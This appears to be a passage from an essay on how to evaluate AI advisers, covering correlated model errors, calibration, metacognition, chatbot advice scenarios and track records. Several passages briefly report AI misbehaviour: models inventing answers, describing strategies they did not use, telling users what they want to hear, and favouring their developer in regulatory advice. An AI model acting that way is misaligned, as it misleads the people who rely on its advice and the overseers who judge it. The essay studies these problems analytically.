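AI systems don't make independent errors, however. Their developers train them on overlapping text, often with similar methods and similar human feedback. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* correlated ones is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ),

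where γ measures how strongly their votes are correlated. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more hardly helps. With γ = 0.4, nine are worth about two. That matches what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the study Hill cites, found for nine language models from seven families. Adding judges after the fifth made almost no difference, and no way of weighting the votes could recover the missing independence.

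Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes more directly by comparing 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models that came from the same company. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options mislead people as well as models. And if the answer key is mistaken, the best models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

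Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that shared bias. The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, but this figure is misleading because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happen, two people who choose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, will have errors with a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

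Shared errors can even make unanimity a bad sign. For example, 14 advisers might all rely on the same misleading source for 20% of questions and get those wrong. On the rest, they might err independently and each be right 87.5% of the time. Each adviser would still be right 70% of the time overall. But all 14 would agree on the right answer to only 12% of questions and on the wrong answer to 20%, so they would be right only 38% of the time when unanimous. A single dissenter would be reassuring, because it would show that they weren't all relying on the misleading source.

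The natural remedy is to make the systems more different, for example by training them on separate text. Giving them different epistemic constitutions would probably help less if they were all trained on the same text. People can provide another opinion if they haven't already consulted the same chatbot. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared and found no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule one out.

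Agreement between AI systems is more useful for detecting dishonesty than for detecting honest mistakes, which the systems could share. Shulman imagines computer scientists on the political left and right each training a system to predict events accurately. If both systems gave the same answer to a disputed question, neither side could easily claim that the other had rigged it. He compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

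### Knowing when not to answer

An adviser that is often wrong can still be worth consulting if it recognises which questions it can't answer and abstains from answering them. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes. If bad advice does four times as much harm as good advice does good, giving advice is better than abstaining only when the advice has more than an 80% chance of being right. If bad advice does 19 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 95%.

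These thresholds work only if the adviser's confidence is well calibrated. Calibration is easier to check than success on one kind of decision, because an examiner can combine hundreds of answers to different questions. But an adviser can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose. If 80% of patients recover, a doctor who tells everyone they have an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the patients who are likely to recover from those who aren't.

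Calibration may also be good on ordinary questions but poor on the rare ones that matter most. The models that predicted journal tiers were more accurate when they were more confident, but KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99% in games it was about to lose. Abstaining has risks too, because the patient must still decide, and doing nothing would have been dangerous in many of the Stanford physicians' cases.

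In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that wisdom lies largely in metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. They regard wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. Such a problem may involve values that people can't put on a single scale, possible outcomes that nobody can list, or a choice that will change what the person wants. Leaving a job to raise a child could involve all three.

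People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal analysis. These methods often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice at times. Metacognition helps a person notice missing information, choose between methods and check whether the result makes sense. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a leading heart specialist consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. Before adopting his view, she considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes his expertise less relevant.

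Johnson and colleagues think current language models have rudimentary metacognition but often invent answers instead of admitting ignorance. Ordinary training may not fix this, because it rewards good outputs whether or not they came from a sensible method. They suggest asking a model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. But a model may describe a strategy it didn't use, so this reward could also teach it to give better-sounding explanations.

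Judging an adviser's metacognition is appealing because an examiner can do it before any results arrive. We can see immediately whether an adviser asked about a patient's earlier treatments, even if we won't know for years whether the operation was a good idea. Experts would still have to judge whether the questions were the right ones. Johnson and colleagues accept that tests beforehand can't fully establish whether an AI system is wise, and recommend introducing such systems into real decisions slowly.

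### Helping people decide how to decide

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It compares the advice its author hoped for with the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave in four scenarios.

In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development. The safety team can't rule out that a new model is deceptive, and rivals are rumoured to be close behind. The hoped-for answer questions whether pausing and continuing are the only options. It suggests pausing for 90 days with clear conditions for resuming, contacting the rivals to check the rumours, and involving the board. It also points out that the belief that one's own company is the most careful is self-serving and hard to verify. The chatbots mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the company head was making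 the decision. They made a similar mistake when an executive asked how to divide computing power between teams, but did better with a product manager who wanted a career change.

In the remaining scenario, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise and cares mainly about passing them and pleasing voters. Forethought wanted the adviser to answer on those terms, then separately mention that a politically unattractive pandemic bill could do enormous good. A couple of the systems mentioned this, but only in passing.

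The comparison is informal. The author spent a couple of days on it and used personal hopes as the standard, so it doesn't show that the preferred advice leads to better decisions. People may also find constant questions about their approach irritating, and a chatbot that raises ethical concerns could push millions of users towards its developer's opinions. Under Forethought's proposed guidelines, the system would therefore challenge people mainly when the stakes are high, and be open about raising something they didn't ask about.

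Even so, this kind of advice can reduce how much people need to trust the adviser. A 90-day pause replaces one large decision with a smaller one that produces information. A patient who tries a pain clinic for three months learns something before risking paralysis. But this works only when waiting does little harm, and in a fast-moving epidemic waiting may be the most dangerous option.

### What would count as a track record

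Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, is more optimistic about testing strategic advice. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that the most trusted strategic thinkers in his circles rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, which AI systems could learn to imitate. Perfect tests may not be necessary, since AI systems have become better at writing clear, maintainable code even though those qualities are hard to measure.

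He suggests testing AI advisers on forecasting, on strategy games such as *Civilization*, and on predicting what particular experts would conclude after careful thought. These tests would expose many weak advisers. But a game has fixed rules, and a system that predicts experts perfectly will repeat their mistakes.

Gooen also suggests that people record an AI system's recommendation now and have the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years grade it. Forecasting systems would predict that grade today, so decision makers would have an estimate without waiting. The future evaluator would have much more information about what happened, but it still couldn't observe what would have happened under the other option. Relying on the forecast also means trusting an evaluator that doesn't exist yet. Researchers could at least test the method on advice whose results are known within a year.

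Gooen doesn't expect good strategic advice to transform everything, because he thinks bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness. He thinks a company with 20% better strategy might gain only 0.5% in profit growth. Other advocates hope that AI advisers with sound judgement would warn against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. But developers have a commercial reason to train such warnings away, and a chatbot may tell each user what that user wants to hear. Shulman gives the example of a regulator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that favours the company. A convincing track record would therefore have to include cases where honest advice was bad for the developer.

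The record would also have to include all the advice the system gave, with the date, the probabilities the system assigned to the results of each option, and what would count as a failure. Examiners should compare the results with those of a simple rule and of people deciding without the system. They should also keep separate records for each version, since further training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

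A hospital could build such a record for the back operation. It could randomly choose which of several hundred patients consult the system as well as a surgeon, then ask all the patients a year later about their pain, their mobility and whether they regret their decision. If the patients who consulted the system did better on average, the next patient would have a good reason to use it. The hospital still wouldn't know whether any particular patient had chosen correctly.

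A government can't run this experiment on pandemics, but it could check many of the smaller claims behind an adviser's recommendation, such as how many patients hospitals will admit in the next two weeks or whether contact tracing is keeping up with new infections. A good record on hundreds of these would justify relying on similar forecasts in the next outbreak. It wouldn't show that the adviser was right about how many weeks of closed schools are worth it to save a life.
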